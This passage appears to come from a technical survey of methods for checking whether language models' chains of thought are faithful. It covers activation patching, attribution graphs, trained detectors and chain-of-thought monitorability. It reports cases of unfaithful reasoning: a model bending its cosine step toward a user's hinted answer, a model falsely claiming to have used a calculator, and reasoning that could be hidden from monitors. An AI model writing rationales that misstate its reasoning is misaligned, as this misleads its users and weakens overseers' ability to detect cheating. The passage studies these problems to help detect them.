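| Method that found the circuits | Wrong choice, signals from another prompt | Average loss (percentage points) | Wrong choice, zeros | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
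| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |

When the replacement signals came from another prompt, the score was wrong fairly often, but the average loss was less than 2 points. Some disagreement is also expected when one measure compares probabilities and the other counts answers. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour with replaced signals, so "worse behaviour" means worse under one particular replacement, not in the intact model.

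To test whether the replaced signals were responsible, they selected 100 pairs in which the wrong choice persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals without changing either circuit. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher score, and the correction also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the same kind of search might also overturn some correct rankings. The result shows that context can determine which circuit scores higher, but not how often it is the main cause of a wrong choice.

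### Adding numbers on a clock face

Sometimes accounts compete because different networks reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Both methods place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The Clock method adds the two angles, as in the earlier trigonometric account of last digits. For 10 + 3, the total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of the 1.

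The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the 10 and the 3. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 15 degrees to 195 degrees, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. This is difficult when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

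If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the methods give c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock score for a correct answer is always 1. The Pizza score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite. Both methods can still give the right answer, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

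Zhong and colleagues used two finer tests on a pair of trained networks, one they identified as Pizza and the other as Clock. The first test measured how similarly small changes to each of the two input vectors affected the scores. The effects should be the same if the network only averages the vectors. The similarity was 99.37% for Pizza and 33.36% for Clock. The second test measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs. Pizza scored 0.17 and Clock scored 0.85.

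In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the same two trained networks and concluded that both use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons that responded to the same spacing of numbers around the circle, and found that the inputs to these neurons formed nearly the same disc in both networks. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, while the Clock method should have produced a ring.

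*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, several groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers and together single one out.

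The finer tests still show that the networks' scores follow different patterns. Whether the networks therefore count as using different algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The disagreement about the disc, however, concerns what happens inside the Clock network, so more measurements could settle it.

### Choosing among accounts that pass

Restricting the alignment to linear functions prevents it from doing most of the calculation itself, but the investigator may then miss a value, such as a hypotenuse, that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether a linear representation is plausible, and acknowledge that they have no principled way to balance an alignment's complexity against its accuracy.

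Testing the account on new interventions is a stronger safeguard, because it can expose an alignment that fits only its training examples. The investigator could try new triangles, or intervene on the same activations while asking the model a different question, such as the length of the longest side. If the activations represent the hypotenuse, replacing 13 with 17 should change that answer too.

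Choosing the simplest account is less reliable. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one account of their networks by simplicity, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. When a model has redundant routes, the smallest circuit that gives the right answer may contain only one of them, so a preference for small circuits would hide the others.

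An investigator could also accept several accounts. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having several accounts may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It need not matter to someone checking a rationale either, if every account that passes includes the step in question. If one account includes the hypotenuse and another doesn't, the investigator needs an intervention for which the two accounts predict different answers.

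### Several routes or several descriptions

A model using several routes at once is different from one computation having several descriptions. In the Dallas example, the route through Texas and the direct association both contributed to "Austin", so a complete description would include both. In the neuron example with two possible thresholds, only one neuron is active, and "at least one" and "both" are two labels for the same activation.

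An investigator can test for separate routes by changing one without the other, for example by replacing the hypotenuse while leaving the remembered perimeter alone. The investigator can't do this with the two labels, because any change to the neuron affects both. Two groups of neurons that can each produce the answer are harder to classify. They may be separate routes, or they may be parts of one larger sum, like the components that add 1, 2, 3 and 4.

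A model may also use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant. Each input could still have a single reasoning chain, but a chain found for one wording of the triangle question might not apply to another wording.

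A model that uses several routes at once challenges the idea of a single reasoning chain more directly than one that fits several descriptions. If a model both calculates and recalls the perimeter, those two causes can't be described as one sequence of steps. Several descriptions mainly weaken the evidence for a chain, because a chain that passes the test may be only one of many accounts that would. The chain may still exist, and some of the descriptions may be the same chain in more or less detail. Whether the model used the hypotenuse would have no definite answer only if accounts that disagreed about it continued to match under every possible intervention. The results on flexible alignments don't establish that, since the alignment for the sentences about giving failed when the names were new.

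## Comparing the rationale with the model's internal states

Once investigators have an account of the computation, they can check whether it agrees with the rationale. Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison by hand for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in one case the attribution graph contradicted a plausible rationale.

### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Researchers asked the model for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The prompt added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and answered 4. Few readers would check the cosine, which is about 0.76 with the angle in radians. That rounds to 0.8, but 5 × 0.76 is 3.8, so the correct answer is 3.

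The graph for the cosine step showed a path from the user's suggested answer, 4, to the model's value for the cosine, 0.8. Features for the suggested answer combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to promote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The model therefore used 4 to arrive at 0.8, although its written reasoning presents 4 as the result of the calculation. Experiments that inhibited features along this path supported this account.

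Two similar prompts gave different results. For floor(5 × √0.64), the model found the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, and the graph matched its written reasoning. For the cosine problem without a hint, the model's written reasoning said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

Editing the text could easily have missed the backward step. If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3, which would show only that the later steps depend on the cosine. A hint test could have detected the backward step, but only if the investigator already suspected the hint. The graph shows where the 0.8 came from, but a person has to build and read a separate graph for each token of interest. Several groups have since tried comparisons that use fewer resources or are more automatic.

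### Moving a state from the rationale into a direct answer

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used activation patching on two models. They gave each model the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the final number. They then copied one layer's activations at one token of the rationale into the same layer at the last token of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the rationale and about half of the layers.

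| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a rationale | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gave the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

For Llama, the last row includes all but six of the roughly 200 problems on which the rationale had led to a wrong answer. In one of these, a woman feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The rationale left out the multiplication by three and gave 6 days. After a patch from the word "need", the model divided 720 by 360 and answered 2, the expected answer.

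Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that activations can hold enough information to solve a problem even when the rationale goes wrong. The 99% figures only weakly support this, because a problem counts as a success if any one of its patches succeeds. A rationale of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed on 99% of problems. The actual success rates were much higher, from 18% to 33% depending on the layer in Llama, so luck isn't the explanation, though the patches may have worked for another, less interesting reason.

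In the cat example, the model could still read the question and wrote out a new solution after the patch. The patch may have done little more than make it work in steps again. Other findings fit this explanation. In Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote a full worked solution, but only 10.8% when it wrote little more than a number. Patches from verbs succeeded more often than patches from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). Patches from early tokens also worked better than patches from late ones, although the model had written fewer results by then. When the model had enough room to keep writing, a single choice of early position and layer recovered up to 80% of the problems, close to the accuracy with an ordinary rationale.

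In Qwen, patching the last layer had the highest success rate, 35.3%. No later layer remains to process that patch, so it can change only the first token of the reply, and any success must come from starting the reply differently.

As a control, the experimenters took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases. The content of a patch therefore matters, but on average more than a hundred random vectors per problem also succeeded. The control did not include patches that had failed, so it doesn't give the success rate of random vectors in general.

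A more telling control would copy the state from a rationale for a different problem. For the triangle with legs 5 and 12, the investigator could use the state at "17" from the rationale for legs 8 and 15, and allow the model only a few tokens of output. As in the earlier swaps, an answer of 34 would suggest that the state carried the hypotenuse, and 40 that it carried the other triangle's perimeter. If the model gave the correct answer, 30, only with the patch, the state would only have helped it to start calculating.

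### Removing what two answers have in common

A model can often reach the same answer with or without a rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test whether the two answers depend on the same features. The model answers directly in one run and after its rationale in another. A sparse autoencoder then lists the features active at the position just before each answer, and the experimenters remove the features on both lists from the direct run. Their score is

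Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, Δp is 0.7, which they take as evidence of a faithful rationale.

They tested this on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, using four sets of arithmetic, logic and science questions. The amount of overlap between the two lists was a poor guide to whether the shared features mattered. Of the questions with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

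The controls are a strength of this study. Removing an equal number of features active in only one run, instead of the shared features, had almost no effect, even when the experimenters matched the overall size of the change. Removing the strongest features of the direct run had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones.

But Δp can be high even when the rationale is unfaithful. Suppose the model recalls 30 for the familiar triangle, and does so again after writing a derivation it doesn't use. Features for right triangles and perimeters would be active both times, and removing them would make 30 less likely. Δp would be high even though the model didn't use the hypotenuse to get 30. Wang and colleagues report checks that the shared features do not merely represent the answer, but those checks don't exclude this case.

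The test also covers only questions on which the direct and the reasoned answers agree. This avoids confusing faithfulness with a gain in accuracy, but it excludes problems such as tracking a long list of cup moves, where the model relies on the written steps to reach the answer. The researchers say they are measuring the reuse of features between two runs and don't claim to have settled what faithfulness is.

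Δp also varies by layer, differing by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recommend reporting either the highest value or the average, and an investigator should choose which one beforehand.

They also found influential shared features that were missing from the rationale. On a question about Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B had an active feature for text translated from Chinese into English, among other things. The rationale covered the difficulties of folk art but not translation. That omission is harmless, but the method would not make a harmful one any more visible in the text.

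### Checking one strategy at a time

Hong and colleagues also used their classifiers to check ordinary models before the training described earlier. For each response, they recorded whether the text described using a strategy, such as going through an intermediate fact, and whether the classifier detected that strategy in the activations.

Their score averages two F1 values, one for the cases where the classifier finds the strategy and one for the cases where it doesn't. If a is the share of responses with a "yes" from both, d the share with a "no" from both, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement, then

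score = ½ × [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)]

On questions with a misleading hint, Qwen3-8B had a = 3.7%, d = 77.2%, b = 10.1% and c = 9.0%. The verdicts agreed on 81% of responses, but the two F1 values were 0.28 and 0.89, and the score was only 0.59. The agreement rate alone would not have shown how badly the text did in the few cases where the hint mattered.

| Task | Score across three models | Most common disagreement |
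|---|---|---|
| Two facts in succession | 0.45 to 0.51 | The text names the intermediate item but the classifier doesn't find it (32% to 54% of responses) |
| Misleading hint | 0.57 to 0.60 | In Llama and Gemma, the classifier finds the hint's influence but the text doesn't admit it (27% to 30%) |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.59 to 0.76 | In Qwen and Gemma, the text adds up but the classifier finds recall (16% to 24%) |

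The classifier may be responsible for much of the gap in the figures for two facts in succession. For a question about the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, the classifier checks for Justin Bieber at the end of Hailey Bieber's name, both in the question and in the first written step. If the model then writes "Justin Bieber" at the end of that step, its last layer must have favoured his name by that point. A "no" from the classifier means that it didn't detect him at the two earlier positions, but the model may still have used his name after writing it.

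In multiplication, the text counts as following the strategy only if its partial products add up to the final number. A model that adds them incorrectly fails this test, even though its text may accurately describe its mistaken reasoning. This matters most for Llama, whose most common disagreement was the reverse of the one in the table. In 26% of its responses, the classifier detected that the model used the partial products, but the written sum was wrong.

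### Training a detector on two graphs

An investigator with thousands of rationales may want one score for each. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built such a detector, called CIE-Scorer, for Llama 3.1 8B. It takes a question and a rationale and works as follows:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions.
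2. It traces an attribution graph restricted to those tokens, and a small neural network compresses the graph into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15.
4. It links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of vector. Every sentence has a link to the next one, and to later ones with similar vectors.
5. It finds the matching between the two graphs with the lowest cost, and a cost above a threshold counts as unfaithful.

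The cost of a matching is

α × (mismatch between links) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between sentences)

where α was 0.4 or 0.5. The researchers call the graph from step 2 internal and the one from step 3 external, though both come from activations, since the second represents the sentence as the model processed it.

On FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of rationales labelled by human experts, the detector correctly classified 69% of rationales for logic questions, 78% for questions about common misconceptions, 77% for algebra problems and 78% for biomedical questions. The best rival methods scored 3 to 12 percentage points lower. But in the benchmark as a whole, 68% of the logic rationales and 77% of the algebra rationales are labelled "faithful", so a detector that always chose that label would do about as well on those two sets. The rationales used in the test may have had a different balance of labels,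 which makes the accuracies hard to judge.

The score also depends on training. The graph encoder learned to make the cost low for rationales labelled faithful and high for the others, so a high cost doesn't measure a natural distance between text and computation. It may reflect any property of the activations that correlates with the labels. Testing detectors on other subjects gives some idea of how general that property is. A detector trained on biomedical questions had as high an F1 score on logic as one trained on logic, but most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the F1 score.

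Shen and colleagues also report that two kinds of unfaithful rationale raise different parts of the cost. Justifications for an answer already chosen mainly increased the mismatch between sentences, while chains whose steps did not really connect mainly increased the mismatch between links. This difference could help an investigator decide what to examine next, but it doesn't show that a particular step, such as the 13, went unused.

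### J-space

Classifiers and graph encoders produce numbers that someone has to interpret. In *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a tool that gives its readout in words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a state in an intermediate layer tends to make the model write, now or later.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give the definition. For layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix

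J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, L is the last layer, and the sum runs over t and all later positions t′. Each entry tells how much one number in the last layer changes, on average, when one number in layer ℓ changes slightly. They averaged it over 1,000 short passages of general text. To read a state, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

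The lens also assigns each token a direction in the activations of layer ℓ, the one that most directly raises that token's score. J-space is the collection of these directions. Each direction is labelled with a token, so an investigator can compare layers 10 and 25 in the same terms and doesn't need labelled examples to produce the readout.

Wang, He and colleagues built VERITAS, a system that uses the J-space to detect unfaithful rationales. They took pairs of rationales for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and divided each rationale into fifths. For every layer and fifth, they averaged the differences between the paired activations and found the words whose J-space directions best matched the average, which they call anchors. VERITAS scores a new rationale on how strongly its states match the anchors, where the matches occur, and how they change across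 the layers and the text. A simple classifier then uses these scores to label the rationale faithful or unfaithful.

They tested it on FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 rationales that follow a misleading hint. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful rationales and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

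| Method, averaged over five sets of questions | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model judges the text | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on activations at the last token | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| VERITAS | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The main weakness of VERITAS is that, for most of the rationales, it measured how a different model processes the text, which can't show how the original model reached its answer. Ten models wrote the rationales in BonaFide and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. VERITAS fed the finished texts to Qwen or Llama and read those models' activations.

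VERITAS did best on BonaFide, at 0.85 and 0.88, and worst on biomedical questions, at 0.64 and 0.62. In BonaFide, a rationale counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint, so the text itself reveals the label, and a model that reads the text will probably represent the admission. Some of the anchors that best separated the two groups were "text", "provided" and "statement", words a rationale might use when it mentions a hint. The language model used as the judge was small and had to decide without reasoning, so its low score is a poor measure of what a careful reader could find in the text.

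### What a readout made of words can miss

The J-lens can show only tokens in the vocabulary, but a computation may use quantities that no single token names. When Claude added 36 and 59, it had a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. The J-lens might show "sixty" or "sum" at that point, but neither word describes the operation.

A state may also affect the model's computation without making any word more likely. An attention head needs information that determines which positions it attends to, and in (4 + 5) × 3, some features kept the model from answering 9. The lens could show a few of these as changes in word scores, but not what they did. Wang, He and colleagues leave the early layers out of part of their analysis because the readouts there are unstable, although the model may identify an intermediate item in those layers.

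The lens also leaves things out because it averages the effect of a small change over general text. A direction that affects the output only in geometry problems would barely register, and the lens can't capture effects that depend on a large change or on a combination of features.

For these reasons, the absence of "thirteen" from a readout would be weak evidence that the model skipped the hypotenuse. Its presence would also be weak evidence that the model computed the hypotenuse, since the word could appear because the text had just mentioned 13. A readout with one word per layer also looks much like a chain of thought, and a reader can easily supply connections between the words that the model never made. Finding out whether the model used the hypotenuse requires changing the state along the "thirteen" direction and checking whether the perimeter changes.

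VERITAS doesn't try to recover such a sequence. Its anchors come from a fixed list of content words, and the ones it reports, such as "assess" and "clearly", are more about how the reasoning is done than about the values in it. It might show that a derivation resembles others that people had called unfaithful, but not what the model did with the 13.

### Labels, controls and cost

The five approaches differ in whether they intervene, how much of the rationale they judge, and what they treat as the truth.

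| Approach | Intervenes on activations? | What it judges | Standard of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a state into a direct answer | Yes | One token at one layer | The correct answer to the problem |
| Removing shared features | Yes | The position before the answer, at one layer | The change in the answer's probability |
| Agreement on a strategy | No | One strategy in one response | A classifier's verdict |
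| CIE-Scorer | No | The whole rationale | Human labels |
| VERITAS | No | The whole rationale | Human labels, or whether the text admits using a hint |

The annotators of FaithCoT-Bench agreed closely with one another, but they applied their criteria only to what they could observe. If a model recalled 30 and wrote a flawless derivation, they would have had no reason to call the derivation unfaithful. A detector trained on their labels learns to predict their judgment from activations, and it would be marked wrong if it flagged the derivation as unfaithful because of the recall.

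Hong and colleagues used a better method to label the multiplication examples: they changed one of the written partial products and checked whether the model's sum changed to match. The resulting classifier still finds only a correlation, but with the outcome of an intervention. They also based their labels for the hint questions on the model's behaviour, by comparing the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint.

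Controls should match the claim. The effect of patching in a state should be compared with the effects of patching in a state from another problem and a random vector. The effect of removing features should be compared with that of removing the same number of other features. A trained detector should be compared with a classifier that is trained on the same labels but uses only the text. The text-based methods compared with VERITAS and CIE-Scorer had no such training, so some of the two detectors' advantage may come from the labels instead of the activations.

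Computing time and memory limit the choice of method for long rationales. The patching experiment requires a new reply for every combination of token and layer. For a 20,000-token rationale in a 32-layer model, that is about 320,000 replies even if only half of the layers are tested. An earlier method that traced full circuits ran out of memory on two of the four question sets, using an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. CIE-Scorer roughly halved the memory by tracing fewer tokens. Calculating Δp takes about 15 seconds, however long the list of features. VERITAS requires one pass over the finished text, but it averages over each fifth of the rationale. In a 20,000-token rationale, each fifth contains 4,000 tokens, so the average would hide a single step.

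To choose which rationales to test by intervention, an investigator could use a detector that takes little compute. If 100 of 1,000 rationales are unfaithful and the detector classifies 75% of each kind correctly, it would flag 75 unfaithful rationales and 225 faithful ones. The investigator would then test 300 rationales instead of 1,000, but three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms and 25 unfaithful rationales would go untested.

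## How strong a verdict the evidence allows

"The rationale is faithful" is a poor way to report the result of these tests, because different readers may take it to mean that the argument is good, that the text mattered, or that nothing important is missing. It is safer to report the strongest specific claim the evidence supports and to say what result would be grounds for withdrawing it.

### Four claims and their evidence

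| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale is a plausible argument | A competent reader checks the steps and finds that they lead to the answer | A step is wrong, or the answer doesn't follow |
| The answer depends on this text | Changing a step before the model continues changes the answer as expected, and harmless edits don't | The answer stays the same, or harmless edits change it just as often |
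| These steps occur inside and are used | Swapping the matching activations gives the answers the causal graph predicts, including on new inputs | The swaps fail on new inputs, or an account without the step explains them equally well |
| The rationale names every important cause | The evidence above for each step, plus a search for hints and other routes that finds nothing important | One unmentioned cause that makes a large difference |

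The claims become harder to establish further down the table, but a claim can be true even if those above it are false. A model that works out 13 and 30 in its first pass and then writes them down has used the steps, although its answer doesn't depend on the written text. The investigator should therefore report on each claim separately.

Withdrawing a claim doesn't establish its opposite, since a model that still answers 30 after an edit may have fallen back on another route.

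Nobody can prove that a rationale names every important cause, because the search may have missed one. An investigator can decide in advance how large an effect counts as important, such as a change of more than 10 percentage points in the answer's probability, and report that the search found no unnamed cause with an effect that large. Even if the search finds none in 300 randomly chosen inputs, such a cause could still be present on about 1% of inputs, and that figure covers only causes the search could detect.

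Separating the claims also answers much of Zaman and Srivastava's objection to hint tests. A rationale's failure to mention a hint is, by itself, evidence only against the claim that the rationale names every important cause.

Barez and colleagues likewise classify failures by what a reader can still conclude. They call a rationale "actively misleading" if it justifies an answer that really came from a hint, but "partially useful" if the model silently corrected an error and reached the right answer. In the second case, the reader can use the answer but shouldn't rely on the rationale as an account of how the model reached it.

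### An audit of the triangle rationale

This example uses an invented model and invented numbers throughout.

The investigator first writes down the claim that, for legs of 5 and 12, the model used a hypotenuse of 13 and added it to the legs to get 30. The graph leaves out the 169, so the audit can't show whether the model used Pythagoras's theorem. The investigator also decides that the internal test will pass if more than half of the swaps give the predicted answer and no more than 5% do so in a control.

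Without written working, the model answers 30 in 49 of 50 runs, so it doesn't need the working for this triangle. On 200 less familiar triangles, it is right 12% of the time without working and 96% with it.

The investigator then changes the 13 in step 5 to 14 and lets the model continue 100 times. The model answers 31 in 62 runs, 30 in 36 and something else in two. In 20 of the 36 runs that end in 30, it writes that the square root of 169 is 13 before it gives the answer, so it probably used step 4 to correct the error. Writing "13.0" instead of "13" leaves the answer at 30 in 99 of 100 runs. The answer therefore usually depends on the text.

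The investigator runs a distributed alignment search on 300 other triangles and finds a subspace that seems to hold the hypotenuse. The investigator then keeps the triangle with legs 5 and 12 as the base and swaps in that subspace's values from 40 new triangles. The model gives the predicted answer in 31 of the 40 swaps. For example, it answers 34 when the source triangle has a hypotenuse of 17. In seven swaps it still gives its original answer of 30, and in two it gives some other answer. Swapping a random subspace of the same size produces the predicted answer only once.

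To check whether the subspace merely pushes the model towards certain perimeters, the investigator repeats the swaps but asks for the longest side. The model gives the source's hypotenuse in 33 of 40 cases, which would be unlikely if the subspace affected only perimeters.

The model may also have recalled the perimeter. In an attribution graph, features for the familiar 5, 12, 13 triangle contribute directly to the answer 30. The investigator removes this direct contribution and the calculation, separately and then together, and records how far the score for 30 is above that of the highest-scoring alternative.

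| What the investigator removes | Lead of 30 over its closest rival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Recall | 4 |
| Calculation | 3 |
| Recall and calculation | −1 |
| The same number of unrelated components | 5.8 |

The model loses the right answer only when both routes are gone. Removing them separately costs 2 and 3 points, but removing them together costs 7, so they partly compensate for each other. A fair verdict would be:

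On this prompt, the model's answer usually depended on the written hypotenuse, and the model used an internal value that behaved like the hypotenuse. It also recalled the perimeter, which the rationale doesn't mention and which would have been enough to produce the answer. These tests don't show how the model obtained 13 for the hypotenuse.

The rationale is unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' definition because it leaves out an important cause. But describing it only as "unfaithful" would omit the fact that the model used the hypotenuse. If only four of the 40 swaps had given the predicted answer, the investigator would have had to drop the claim about the internal step and keep the one about the text.

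### When the verdict is a proportion

People often want a verdict on a model's rationales for a whole class of problems. Suppose an investigator tests a second invented model on 200 right triangles, with several swaps for each. On 140 of them, the answer follows the swapped hypotenuse. On the other 60, the answer stays at the original perimeter, and the model stops giving that answer when the recall route is removed. The model therefore uses the stated step on 70% of these triangles and relies on recall for the rest. If the 200 are a random sample of the class, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems on which the model uses the stated step is about 63% to 76%.

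Neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" describes this model well, and the 70% can mislead too if the investigator doesn't say which triangles it covers.

| Triangles | Number tested | Number on which the model uses the hypotenuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in textbooks | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Others | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

If four-fifths of the triangles on a homework sheet were common ones, the model would use the hypotenuse only about 30% of the time. For the triangle with legs 5 and 12, 16% is a better estimate than 70%, and testing that triangle directly is better still.

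A figure of 70% could also mean that the written step supplies 70% of the support for every answer and recall supplies the rest. Every rationale would then be incomplete in the same way, whereas in the table most rationales describe a step the model used and the others describe one it didn't. An average over all the triangles can't distinguish these cases, so the investigator should also report results for individual triangles.

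### What an incomplete rationale can still predict

Someone who wants to catch a model cheating needs its reasoning to be monitorable, but may not need a full account of its computation. OpenAI, in its account of work by Guan and colleagues (2025), points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable reader can learn more from the same text. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, so a rationale that accurately records each step in a private shorthand is faithful even though a reader can't use it to predict anything.

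The reverse is also possible. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a hypothetical case in which a model is given a hard problem and a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can easily tell that it didn't solve the original problem.

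METR calls a rationale strictly faithful if it states that the model used the clue. Under METR's relaxed standard, a rationale also counts as faithful if it shows every major step in working out the clue. To compare the two standards, the researchers gave three models clues of varying difficulty, along with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve. They required whole-number answers because models can guess multiple-choice ones. In a check on 198 multiple-choice science questions without clues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 wrong, then answered 16 of those correctly on a second attempt. In a hint test, researchers could easily have attributed such changes to the hint.

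In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. The researchers found only three in which the rationale plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and they weren't sure about those. A second model, which read the rationales without seeing the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs in which the first model used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which it didn't. The second model did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, although the first model often used these without acknowledging it in the rationale.

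These results support METR's claim that an unfaithful rationale can be informative, but the test made detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had to tell the models to use the clues, and the instructions left odd phrases in the text. The runs with and without clues also used different kinds of prompt. If only one run in 100 used a clue, a detector with the same error rates would raise nearly four false alarms for every correct one.

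METR also expects monitoring to work less well for simple behaviour. For example, a model reviewing a job application may not need to write about a protected characteristic to take it into account. In a replication of a related Google DeepMind study on 11 models, Dhoot found that models followed simple hints unfaithfully much more often than a baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to that rate.

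Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by distinguishing a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so. Some of the reasoning has to pass through the text on tasks the model can't do without writing, while on easier tasks the model may tend to write it down without needing to. They argue that reading rationales is a useful extra safeguard even though they are incomplete, but warn that a harmless-looking rationale is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations. Finding a written plan to cheat is therefore much more informative than not finding one.

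OpenAI uses three kinds of test, which suit different sorts of prediction:

- Researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the rationale why the behaviour changed.
- They choose a problem with only a few valid solutions and check whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- They measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and check whether a monitor can predict it.

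The triangle shows a clear weakness in the test based on valid solutions, since a model can recall the answer without taking any of the listed steps. But across 24 test environments, reading the rationale was almost always much more effective than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" helped further, and the reasoning the model wrote before replying revealed more than the reply.

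Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease from earlier models. Definitions of the term vary too. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* bases its score partly on faithfulness, so the score can't show how useful an unfaithful rationale is. A report on monitorability should name the model, the monitor and the property the monitor was used to predict.

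### How many papers rely on the rationale

Barez and colleagues' survey of 1,000 papers gives some idea of how often researchers assume more than a plausible argument. They collected the most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and used a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract. A program extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, including the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and sentences with words related to interpretability. GPT-4o then assigned the paper to one of five levels:

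- The paper makes no claim that the rationale makes the model interpretable.
- It uses such language only as framing.
- It shows rationales to people as explanations, but none of its results depend on their being accurate.
- Its method treats the rationale as an account of the computation, for example by diagnosing errors from it.
- It relies on the rationale for safety or to justify deployment.

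To choose a paper's level, GPT-4o had to identify which of the paper's claims would be false if rationales did not reflect the computation. It put 18.6% of the papers at the fourth level and 3.1% at the fifth, which add up to the headline figure of 21.7%. Another 15.2% only showed rationales to readers as explanations.

An earlier version of the survey, from July 2025, covered the same period but used a different prompt and different categories.

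| Papers that relied on the rationale | July 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 24.4% | 21.7% |
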